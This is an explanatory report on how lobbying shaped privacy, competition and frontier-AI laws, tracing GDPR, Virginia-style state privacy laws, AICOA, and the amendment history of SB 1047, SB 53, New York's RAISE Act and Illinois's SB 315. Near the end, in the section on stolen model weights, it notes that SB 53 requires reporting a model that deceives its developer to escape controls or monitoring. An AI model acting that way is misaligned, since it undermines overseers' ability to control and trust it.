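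The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile this with the 98 issues by suggesting that a few entrenched groups do influence policy, while the total resources on opposing sides cancel out. Baumgartner and colleagues had in effect tested part of this idea by counting how many of *Fortune* magazine's 25 most powerful lobbying groups were on each side. They found no link between that number and success, partly because those groups opposed one another on 17 issues.

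### What it takes to prove capture

Regulatory capture is a more serious charge than influence and needs more evidence. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set out a demanding standard for proving it in their edited book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Critics should first say what policy would serve the public, and give reasons that others can challenge. They should then show that the actual policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, they need evidence that the industry intended this shift and did something that plausibly caused it.

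A rule that suits an industry is therefore not enough to show that lobbying harmed the public, as Tran and colleagues also note in their study of comments on AI. If an agency extends an incident-reporting deadline from three to 15 days after developers ask for it, the developers benefit. The public might benefit too, if most early reports are false alarms that waste investigators' time. A critic would have to show that the longer deadline makes people less safe and that the agency would probably not have chosen it without the developers' pressure.

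Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, in which a distorted rule still does more good than harm, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the rule. Evidence of weak capture is a reason to repair the rule rather than abolish it.

Van Orden's *Power Play* gives an example of causal evidence. It studies what happened when limits on electric utilities' campaign contributions were loosened. Utilities gave only about $45,000 more a year, and the state commissions that set their prices allowed them about $4 million more in annual returns. This is much stronger evidence of influence than a rule that merely pleases an industry, but proving capture would also require showing that the extra returns exceeded what the utilities needed to provide good service.

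### Questions to ask about a claim of influence

Few claims about a particular AI rule will come with an experiment or a change in the law to test them. These questions can still expose a weak one:

- What exactly did the group ask for, and did it ask before the decision or after?
- Who else wanted the same change, including the lawmaker who made it?
- What were opponents doing at the time?
- If the group "won" because a bill died, how often do similar bills die anyway?
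- Does any document or witness connect the request with the decision?
- Who is making the claim, and would they gain clients, donations or votes if people believed it?
- How much did the change alter what companies actually have to do?

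## Pressure kept up over years: privacy and competition law

An interest group that loses a vote can come back next year, try a different institution, or wait for the law to pass and then try to influence how officials apply it. Companies and their critics have fought over privacy and competition law in these ways for long enough that we can see what happens to a law after its first draft.

### What it takes to keep going

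Sustained pressure needs permanent staff, steady funding and records of past drafts. A lobbyist who has kept every version of a bill can tell a new aide why the last sponsor dropped a clause and offer wording to replace it. *Laboratories of Capture*, a study by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for the campaign group Issue One, reports that Ryan Harkins of Microsoft marked up a privacy bill in Washington State in 2019, testified for Virginia's in 2021 and gave Alaska's legislators a 30-minute presentation in 2022. Daniel Zolnikov, a state senator in Montana, complained that national lobbyists spend years on privacy legislation while lawmakers in his state get weeks.

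Some lobbyists learned internet policy as lawmakers. Erika Mann specialised in it during ten years in the European Parliament. She then led an industry association and later Facebook's lobbying in Brussels, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013).

Supporters can greatly raise a bill's chance of passing by reintroducing it. Suppose it has a 20% chance of passing each year, whatever happened the year before. Its chance of passing is then 36% within two years and 67% within five (1 − 0.8⁵). Opponents have to stop it every time, but they benefit from each delay. If the law would cost an industry $200 million a year, a $20 million campaign that delays it for one year saves ten times its cost, even if the law then passes unchanged.

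Groups can also shift venue by taking an issue to another body, such as a court, a governor, the voters or a higher level of government. After a law passes, they can ask for a later start date, comment on the regulator's guidance, or try to influence which cases it pursues. If the law is vague, they can also argue over what it means. Hildén (2019) points out in *The Politics of Datafication* that the EU's 1995 data protection law let companies process personal data for their "legitimate interests", but the joint body of national regulators did not explain what that meant until 2014.

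Companies usually keep lobbying longer than advocacy groups because the regulated business funds the work and has a reason to continue every year. Advocacy groups have to renew their grants, and their supporters may lose interest after a defeat. The groups that have lasted in privacy policy had sympathetic officials to work with and a legal right to file complaints, which lets a few lawyers force a very large company to defend itself.

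### The GDPR, from proposal to law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations collect and use information about people in the EU. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, after public consultations in 2009 and 2011. Privacy groups wanted strict consent rules, limits on data collection and a way to bring complaints on behalf of many people. Many companies wanted more self-regulation, looser consent rules and duties that varied with the risk.

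Hildén compared these requests with each draft of the law. Business groups dominated the consultations, yet the Commission's draft was closer to what privacy groups wanted. In 2009, BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, had suggested a right to have data deleted and a right to move it to another service. More than 100 respondents discussed the deletion right in 2011, often critically, but the Commission kept both. Companies did keep collective lawsuits out. The Commission's justice department led the work and already had close ties to national privacy regulators, so it may already have been inclined to agree with the privacy groups.

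In the European Parliament, the draft went to the civil liberties committee, where Jan Philipp Albrecht, a Green and a privacy activist, led work on it. By March 2013, members had proposed 3,133 amendments and the committee had postponed its vote, according to Agence Europe's *Vote postponed after 3133 personal data amendments introduced* (2013). JD Supra gives a total of almost 4,000, which probably includes more than 670 amendments to a companion law on police data.

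A group of activists, including the Austrian Max Schrems, rated the amendments on a website called LobbyPlag. They judged that 1,263 would weaken privacy, 943 would strengthen it and 953 would do neither. They also compared the amendments' wording with leaked lobbying papers. About a quarter of the amendments from the British Conservative Malcolm Harbour contained lobbyists' text, according to Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation* briefing. Marco Maas, who set up the site, told The Independent that one German member had no idea where the wording of an amendment had come from.

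Green and Pirate members also copied text, in their case from digital rights groups. One of them, Eva Lichtenberger, argued that the two sides were still unequal because industry sent far more material. Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, warned that evidence of heavy lobbying is only the start of an explanation. Any member can propose an amendment, and most amendments fail.

Hildén therefore ran plagiarism software on the changes that Parliament finally approved. The leaked paper with the largest overlap, 16%, came from European Digital Rights, a privacy group. The paper from the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham) had a 12% overlap, but most of those matches were phrases from the Commission's draft, and only one passage looked copied. Most of the copied text that had caused the scandal seems to have disappeared before the vote, although text matching misses deletions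 and thorough rewording.

In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from large technology companies. Members who had been weakening the draft now risked looking like those companies' allies, and privacy activists pressed for stricter amendments. In October the committee approved its text by 49 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, SCL reported.

The Snowden revelations had much less effect on the Council, where national governments negotiate. Its draft included most of the suggestions from the group Hildén calls the free data lobbyists, and when the Council and Parliament had changed the same provision differently, the final text usually followed the Council's version. The table follows five requests through the drafts.

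| Request | Some of its supporters | First draft to include it | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-protecting default settings | National regulators, BEUC | Commission | Included |
| Duties that depend on the level of risk | AmCham | Council | Included |
| "Unambiguous" instead of explicit consent | Microsoft, AmCham | Council | Included |
| A separate category for data with names replaced by codes | AmCham, Yahoo | Parliament | Left out |
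| A role for unions in rules on employees' data | European trade unions | Parliament | Left out, but countries may allow it |

Hildén concludes that taking part early matters more for advocacy groups than for large companies, which can still influence the rules later through national governments. Records released by the Dutch government support this. They show that its negotiators were overwhelmed with requests, nearly all from organisations that wanted weaker rules. But the governments also had their own reasons to weaken the draft, such as wanting exemptions for public authorities, and the study did not have records of each country's position.

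Business was also divided over the GDPR. The paper *Choosing lobbying sides* found that finance and retail firms had reasons to oppose the law, but that a large and varied group of firms on the other side outmatched them. European telecommunications companies, for example, wanted the law to cover their American competitors.

The compromise approved in April 2016 still made the rules for companies much stricter. It set the maximum fine at 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, twice the percentage in the Commission's draft.

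### Enforcing the GDPR, then reopening it

Schrems was already using complaints and lawsuits before the GDPR passed. In 2011 he complained about Facebook to the Irish privacy regulator, which did not investigate. He complained again after the Snowden revelations, and went to the Irish High Court when the regulator rejected his complaint. The High Court referred the case to the EU's highest court, which in October 2015 struck down the agreement that companies used to send Europeans' data to the United States. The Commission negotiated a replacement, which the EU court struck down in 2020.

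On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, Schrems's organisation, noyb, and other groups filed complaints with four national regulators. The French regulator later fined Google €50 million. Commentators calculated that Google earned that much in about four hours, but the decision also rejected the way the company obtained users' consent, which mattered more to its business than the fine.

Companies also kept lobbying. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, and others would have made it easier to train AI on personal data. *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies*, published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, presents an analysis by campaigners that matched parts of the proposal to messages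 from Google, Microsoft, Meta and their associations. The analysis put the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million two years earlier.

The match suggests that lobbying had an effect, but EU institutions had also made it a priority to cut the cost of regulation for European firms. The lobbying did not persuade national governments on the most important point, the definition of personal data. In October 2026, the Council kept the existing definition, according to Lexie White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. EU privacy regulators had warned against changing it.

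The Council did accept changes that would help companies train AI, including one allowing them to use some sensitive data with safeguards. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, summed up the Council's position as more AI training and less data protection. The Swedish business federation complained instead that the Council was backing away from simplifying the GDPR (Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*).

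Members of the European Parliament proposed more than 1,000 amendments, and noyb rated them on a new website, GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. noyb counted 248 amendments from the centre-right European People's Party that would weaken privacy and 24 that would strengthen it. For the Greens, it counted 8 that would weaken privacy and 25 that would strengthen it. noyb campaigns against the changes, but its ratings closely resemble the party pattern that LobbyPlag found 13 years earlier. A conservative member may want lighter rules without hearing from any lobbyist, so the party pattern is weak evidence of lobbyists' influence in either year.

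A split inside the European People's Party then halted Parliament's negotiations, according to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*. In November 2026, a year after the proposal, a broad coalition that included the French human rights league LDH was still urging lawmakers not to give up citizens' rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). Parliament must settle its own position before it can begin negotiating a final text with the Council.

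### Virginia's template and California's ballot

Congress has never passed a general privacy law, so American companies and privacy groups have fought mostly in the states. California acted first because Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy property developer, could go around the legislature. In 2018 he collected enough signatures to put a privacy law to the state's voters. Companies disliked this prospect because the legislature cannot easily amend a law that voters have approved. Legislators passed the California Consumer Privacy Act that June, and Mactaggart withdrew his proposal in return.

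He went back to the ballot in 2020 with a stricter measure, and voters approved it. It created a state privacy agency and restricted the legislature's power to weaken the law. Few groups can copy this method, since collecting signatures costs millions of dollars and about half the states, including Virginia, don't let citizens propose laws.

Virginia passed its law in 2021. Amazon's lobbyist wrote the text and gave it to the sponsor, Senator Dave Marsden, according to Zeng and colleagues, who drew on a Reuters investigation. The digital rights group EFF wrote at the time that the bill was based on a failed Washington State bill that large technology companies had also backed. The lobbyist therefore seems to have adapted an existing text. Legislators introduced the bill on 20 January, and both chambers had passed it by 2 March.

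Virginia's privacy law lets people opt out of some uses of their data instead of requiring companies to ask first. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so people cannot sue. A coalition of consumer groups asked for major changes and did not get them. One member said the bill offered "an illusion of privacy", according to Consumer Federation of America's *Virginia Legislature, Ignoring Consumer Groups, Steamrolls Bad Privacy Bill toward Enactment* (2021). VPAP's *HB2307* page lists 17 organisations that disclosed lobbying on the House version, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Volkswagen and a gas company. None is a consumer group, but the list may be incomplete because Virginia does not require lobbyists to name the bills they work on.

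Amazon's political donations in Virginia rose from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. The company was also building its second headquarters there, so it had other reasons to seek legislators' support. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* also cited confidential documents in which Amazon staff described killing or undermining privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states. Those documents are much better evidence of what Amazon wanted than of what it achieved, because the staff had reason to impress their managers.

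Amazon answered that it preferred one federal privacy law to a "patchwork" of state rules, as Lincoln Daily News reported. Companies later used the same argument for preempting state AI laws. In the meantime, their lobbyists took the Virginia model from state to state. Many worked for the State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Zeng and colleagues describe what happened next in several legislatures:

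- Utah (2022): A lobbyist for the coalition helped write the law and told a committee that he hoped other states and Congress would adopt it.
- Connecticut (2020–22): The Senate majority leader twice failed to pass a stronger bill. His first version let people sue companies. Another senator then negotiated a milder law with Andrew Kingman of the coalition. Consumer Reports supported it to prevent something weaker.
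- Montana (2023): Kingman privately asked Zolnikov to abandon the Connecticut model, which Kingman promoted in Maryland three months later. Zolnikov refused the most far-reaching changes.
- Maine (2023–24): A strict bill competed with a milder one that lobbyists for Meta and a cable company had helped to draft. The strict bill drew 256 lobbying reports, more than any other that session. Neither passed.

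In Virginia, Utah and Connecticut, named lobbyists worked on the text with the sponsors, which is strong evidence that companies influenced the wording. How much the lobbying explains the spread of similar laws is less clear. Legislators often borrow from other states to save work, and a business operating in ten states saves money if the laws match. Zeng and colleagues also chose seven states that illustrate their argument.

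Not all later states accepted the template. Maryland passed a law in 2024 that limits what data companies may collect. Zeng and colleagues report that no state passed an industry-written privacy bill in 2025. They interpret this as resistance, but nearly twenty states already had privacy laws, and the states most open to the template had probably adopted it by then.

### A competition bill that never reached a vote

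The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest online platforms from favouring their own products over those of rivals that depend on them. For instance, Amazon could not have unfairly ranked its own goods above another seller's. The bill came out of an 18-month House investigation. The House Judiciary Committee narrowly approved one version in June 2021, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved another by 16 votes to 6 in early 2022 (Demand Progress, 2025).

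The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, Amazon and Apple, paid for a multimillion-dollar television campaign against the bill. Senator Amy Klobuchar and the other sponsors called the advertisements dishonest but suggested they might be working (Next TV's *Sponsors Urge Action on Bipartisan Big Tech Competition Bill*).

Fortune (2022) reported that Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since 2021. Common Dreams (2022) reported a wider count by Public Citizen, which put spending by the bill's opponents at $277 million and by its supporters at $45 million. These totals include their lobbying on every issue.

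Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, promised in May 2022 to hold a vote on the bill by early summer. He later told donors it lacked the 60 votes it needed, according to PYMNTS. In late July, Klobuchar attributed the delay to the Senate's schedule, which included an upcoming vote on a major climate and health bill (Competition Policy International's *Klobuchar Says Big Tech Bills Will Have To Wait Till After Summer*). The bill's supporters insisted in September that they had the votes.

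In December, congressional leaders left the bill out of the year's final spending package but included three narrower competition measures, according to the Los Angeles Times article *How Big Tech defeated the biggest antitrust push in decades* (2022). Republicans took control of the House the following month.

Schumer's count and the advertising campaign could both be part of the explanation, since the campaign may have lost the bill some of the 60 votes it needed. A crowded calendar explains a delay in August better than one lasting the whole year. Because the Senate never voted on the bill, nobody can check Schumer's count against the sponsors', and individual senators did not have to choose publicly between the companies and the bill.

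CCIA's campaign was still running when the sponsors later reintroduced the bill. CCIA's *Don’t Break What Works Campaign Releases Statement on the Reintroduction of AICOA* said "Congress was right to reject this framework before", although neither chamber had voted on the bill.

### What to look for in AI laws

These cases suggest several questions to ask about the history of frontier-model rules. The first is whether opponents asked for each delay, and whether a costly duty was removed or reduced during it.

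If a mild first law is serving as a template, later states should copy its limits as well as its duties, and the same lobbyists should recommend it in each state capital. A state that adds a duty, as Illinois did with compulsory audits, counts against this explanation, because stricter legislators can also build on a published law.

The effects of staying involved after a law passes take longer to appear. The Commission proposed reopening the GDPR nine and a half years after its approval, and the first American frontier-model laws date only from 2025. Early signs would include requests to postpone the start date, comments on guidance and complaints to the regulator. It also matters who can go to court, as Schrems could to challenge a regulator, whereas Virginians have to rely on their attorney general to enforce the state's privacy law.

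## What happened to the state frontier-model bills

State legislatures sent four frontier-model bills to governors between 2024 and 2026. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed the first, SB 1047. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 became law, but California and New York removed many of the stricter duties from their bills in the process. Drafts, committee reports and interviews with sponsors link some of these cuts to the groups that asked for them.

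### SB 1047, amended and then vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million.

Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training such a model, be able to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor. They would not have been allowed to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum fine would have been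 $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat offence.

In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to punish companies for actual harm instead of policing their safety plans in advance, and to drop a planned agency called the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly's appropriations committee made both changes in large part that August. The attorney general could no longer seek penalties unless harm had occurred or was imminent, and the committee removed the division but kept a Board of Frontier Models. Wiener, the bill's author, said the amendments addressed Anthropic's core concerns. This is good evidence of influence, because Anthropic made its requests before the changes and Wiener linked the changes to the company.

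Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. San Francisco Public Press reported 165 opponents on the industry's side. Nancy Pelosi and several other members of Congress from Newsom's own party also objected.

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence, and appointed a group of experts to advise him.

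Newsom's dislike of stringent standards explains both the veto and his signing of SB 53 a year later better than his complaint about size does. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it has no shutdown requirement, no ban on dangerous releases and much smaller fines. The veto message does not show whether he already disliked stringent standards or came to dislike them because of the lobbying campaign.

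### SB 53 gains audits in July and loses them in September

The experts published their report in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. They recommended that developers disclose how they manage risks, that governments collect reports of accidents, and that outsiders check companies' claims. They also warned against using company size to decide whom to regulate, because small developers such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models.

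California's Senate had already passed Wiener's new bill, SB 53, by 37 votes to 0 in May. But at that point the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, so the vote is weak evidence of support for regulating developers. Wiener added the main duties on 8 July. He also wrote to several AI companies asking for suggestions, according to *Politico*.

Later that month, the Assembly's privacy committee made the bill stricter, with Wiener's agreement. From 2030, developers would need an independent audit every year of whether they had followed their own safety protocols. The committee's staff wrote that companies should not assess themselves, just as students should not grade their own exams. They chose 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow.

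The staff also cited New York's RAISE Act as a precedent for audits, apparently by mistake. Their footnote links to an earlier print of the bill. A summary by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025) of the version the legislature passed mentions an annual review of the safety protocol but no outside audit.

The July amendments made the bill stricter, but they also exempted developers with annual revenue of $100 million or less. The staff took that figure from a proposal Anthropic had published that month.

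Legislators published a very different version of the bill on 5 September. The Assembly passed it a week later, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September analysis that the bill's authors had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", and warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

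The opposition had put many of those concerns in writing. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations sent a long letter about the 8 July draft. They got much of what they asked for:

- The attorney general lost the power to change which developers the law covers. A state department may now only recommend changes to the legislature.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
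- Developers no longer had to describe their safety measures "in specific detail".
- A model card, the document that companies already publish with a new model, could serve as the required transparency report.
- The definition of catastrophic risk no longer covered information available elsewhere, lawful federal activity, or harm to which the model had not materially contributed.
- A false statement about risk was no longer a violation if the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

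The associations did not get four changes they wanted: a test based on a model's risk instead of the developer's size, more than 15 days to investigate incidents, 60 days to correct violations before paying a fine, and clearer limits on responsibility for models that others had modified. They continued to oppose the bill unless legislators amended it further.

The match between the letter and the September text is strong evidence that the associations, or companies making the same points, influenced these clauses. The evidence is weaker for the removal of the audits, because the associations' July letter addressed a draft that did not yet contain them. The committee's explanation cites opponents in general but does not identify who objected or what they said.

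It is also unclear who wanted to raise the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The associations opposed any such threshold, and Anthropic had publicly suggested the lower figure. Companies with revenue between the two amounts would have gained most.

The July draft capped fines at $10,000 for an accidental, harmless violation and $10 million for repeatedly and knowingly creating a serious danger. The final law has a single cap of $1 million, and the amount depends on severity. The maximum fine for the worst violations is therefore 90% lower, but a company that files a document late could in theory pay more than under the draft, as the associations complained.

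David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has helped draft state AI bills, told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that lobbyists arrive late in the process and ask legislators to replace "shall" with "may". Legislators made few of SB 53's duties optional in this way, and companies must still publish frameworks and follow them. Legislators mainly changed the definitions, which determine who has a duty and when.

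### What the sponsors and companies said about SB 53

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that the whistleblower protections changed after companies pressed Wiener's team about insiders revealing trade secrets or damaging firms' reputations. He said Encode took these concerns seriously and looked for a balance. The final law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Two of the bill's early supporters, The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, regretted the change.

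The law protects eligible employees who speak up before harm occurs, contrary to what San Francisco Public Press reported. They need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. They do not have to prove that the harm will happen. The more serious loss is that most of the workforce, including contractors, does not qualify.

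Wiener said he could not remember the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet and "technical assistance" from Anthropic. Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill, according to San Francisco Public Press, and was the only major AI company to endorse it publicly.

In its letter of support, Anthropic argued that the law would make existing good practice mandatory, so laboratories could not abandon it under competitive pressure. It also praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. In August 2025, OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had accepted similar federal or European ones. The bill's September text partly did this by letting the state accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

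The balance of organised opinion had changed since SB 1047. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) listed 48 supporters of SB 53, including unions, AI safety groups and the state Democratic Party, and eight opponents. But one association on the list may represent hundreds of companies, so these counts don't measure how much power each side had.

When San Francisco Public Press asked for legislative records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but nothing sent directly to Wiener or his staff. California law allows legislators to withhold such correspondence but does not require it. Those messages could show who first proposed dropping the audits.

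### The RAISE Act, replaced after it passed

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than SB 53. It banned unsafe releases and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto it.

San Francisco Public Press reported that during those months OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future lobbied Hochul to bring the bill into line with SB 53. It also cited reporting by *City & State New York* that she sent the sponsors a draft replacing their entire bill with language taken almost word for word from California's. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December, on condition that the legislature pass an agreed replacement.

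San Francisco Public Press published two conflicting accounts of what the sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, had won. In December it reported that they had resisted the rewrite and kept their stronger accountability and liability rules. After they introduced the replacement, it called the text a "wholesale rewrite" and estimated that the provisions taken from SB 53 were about 95% the same as California's wording.

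The later account is right about the rewrite. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the whole article the legislature had passed and replaces it with a new one. The new article drops the ban on unsafe releases and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators passed the replacement in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

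The sponsors did keep or gain some things that California lacks:

- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, not 15 days. The period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to delay the deadline by postponing a formal finding.
- Companies must describe their safety measures "in detail", the kind of requirement that California had dropped.
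- A new office in the Department of Financial Services enforces registration and charges large developers for its costs. They may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names their major owners.
- The department can write rules, including ones that might add reporting or publication duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

The two laws are similar in effect today, but New York's regulator could make that state's law stricter without another vote. San Francisco Public Press therefore overstated the similarity when it called them nearly indistinguishable in effect. The regulator's power also gives companies a reason to keep lobbying it.

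New York legislators probably dropped the outside audit requirement before the June vote, which would mean Hochul could not have been responsible for removing it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the state initially passed the requirement and removed it after months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. But the law that Hochul's amendment repealed came from the later print of the bill, which seems to have contained no such requirement.

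The evidence is better on where the replacement text came from. Industry asked for California's text, Hochul proposed it, and the sponsors accepted most of it. Gounardes confirmed that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. "We could not get them to see our point of view", he told San Francisco Public Press. He also said that venture capitalists had put a lot of pressure on the negotiations.

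None of this establishes why Hochul wanted it. Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, who heads the association Tech:NYC, helped her raise money in San Francisco while her decision was pending. But Bores co-hosted a New York event, attended by AI experts and engineers, that raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. She ended up giving each side something. The negotiations were private, and her public signing memo referred only to "certain clarifications" of what companies must report.

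### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, unanimously in the House and nearly unanimously in the Senate, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes it as largely modelled on the California and New York laws, with audits added.

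The Illinois law requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Whistleblower protections start in January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

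OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, although they had backed rival proposals in the state that spring. Trade groups criticised it, warning about liability, the lack of settled standards and the effects on open-source developers, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. The NYU Stern Center describes fierce opposition from a technology lobby that did not include either company. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Trump administration also strongly opposed such state laws.

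The audits are procedural, so a developer with a vague or modest framework could pass while taking large risks. This may be one reason the laboratories could accept them. OpenAI also wanted other states to pass similar laws so that the rules would be uniform, according to PulseAugur's *Illinois passes landmark AI safety law, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic*. A company with that aim may accept an extra duty if it makes the common standard easier to defend.

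Pritzker presented the law as a response to inaction in Washington. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes him as saying that many in the federal government were "captive to special interests". Two of the companies that the law regulates supported it.

### Six versions compared

The July 2025 row for SB 53 includes the privacy committee's amendments. "Danger to life" means an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

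| Version | Who is covered | Outside audits | Incident reports | Whistleblowers | Maximum fine | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations and $100m in cost | Yes | 72 hours | Employees, contractors, advisers | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Ban on releases with unreasonable risk; attorney general could go to court |
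| SB 53, July 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100m revenue | Yearly from 2030 | 15 days; 24 hours if danger to life | Employees, contractors, advisers, board members | $10,000 to $10m, by seriousness | None |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500m revenue | None | Same deadlines, fewer incidents | Employees in safety-risk roles | $1m | None |
| RAISE, passed June 2025 | Over $100m spent on training compute | Apparently none | 72 hours | Apparently left to existing state law | $10m, then $30m | Ban on releases with unreasonable risk |
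| RAISE, amended March 2026 | Same as final SB 53 | None | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger to life | Left to existing state law | $1m, then $3m | No safety test, but large developers must register |
| SB 315, signed July 2026 | Most duties only above $500m revenue | Yearly from 2028 | 15 days in CSIS's comparison; 72 hours in Particle News | Yes | $1m, then $3m | None reported |

The Illinois deadline is more likely to be the 15 days CSIS gives, because CSIS compared the finished laws, while Particle News summarised the bill before Pritzker signed it.

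All three laws leave fines to the attorney general, as Virginia's privacy law does. Members of the public can't sue a developer for violating its framework, so enforcement will depend on each attorney general's staffing and interest.

### How stolen model weights dropped out of the reports

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The July draft of SB 53 required developers to report any "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights within 15 days, even if no one had been harmed. Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the company's systems.

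In September, California legislators amended the clause to require that the theft also result "in death or bodily injury". The original RAISE Act had no such condition. Gounardes's spokesman said the sponsors had seen theft alone as enough of a warning sign to require a report. Hochul's replacement for the act copied California's condition into New York's law.

Suppose a spy copies the weights on 1 March and the developer finds out on 3 March. The deadline for reporting the theft would have been:

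- 18 March under the July draft of SB 53
- 6 March under the RAISE Act as first passed
- none under either final law, unless the theft leads to a death or injury

The 24-hour rule for emergencies doesn't cover this gap. It applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent danger, and the theft of a model doesn't count as one until someone has been hurt. By then the developer may be unable to tell that its stolen model was involved, because the thief controls the copy.

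One of the four kinds of reportable incident still requires no injury. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This could give officials early warning of a model behaving dangerously, but not of the theft of a model.

There was a reasonable case for narrowing the July clause. Read literally, it could have covered an engineer who opened a file without permission, and many minor reports might have hidden the serious ones. Legislators could have solved that problem by limiting the clause to outsiders or substantial copies. Instead, they required a report only after an injury, which removes the warning the report was supposed to provide.

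In their July letter, the associations asked Wiener to "eliminate vague triggers" for incident reports, but they did not mention stolen weights. The committee listed the narrower incident definitions among the changes made for opponents. Industry therefore probably requested the change in California, but this does not show who made the request. In New York, the evidence suggests that the change came from Hochul's office, and Gounardes says she would not compromise on it.

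Congress could still take the other approach. The FRONTIER Act would require unauthorised access to model weights to be reported within 72 hours, even if it caused no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

### Other explanations for the cuts

The California and New York bills may have become weaker partly for reasons other than industry pressure. Newsom had already vetoed one of Wiener's bills, so Wiener had reason to remove anything that might prompt another veto, even if no company asked him to. This probably explains why SB 53 never included a release ban or compulsory shutdown, but it explains the September cuts less well. In his veto message, Newsom called for "severe consequences for bad actors" that were clear and enforceable, which does not suggest that he would have insisted on reducing the top fine from $10 million to $1 million.

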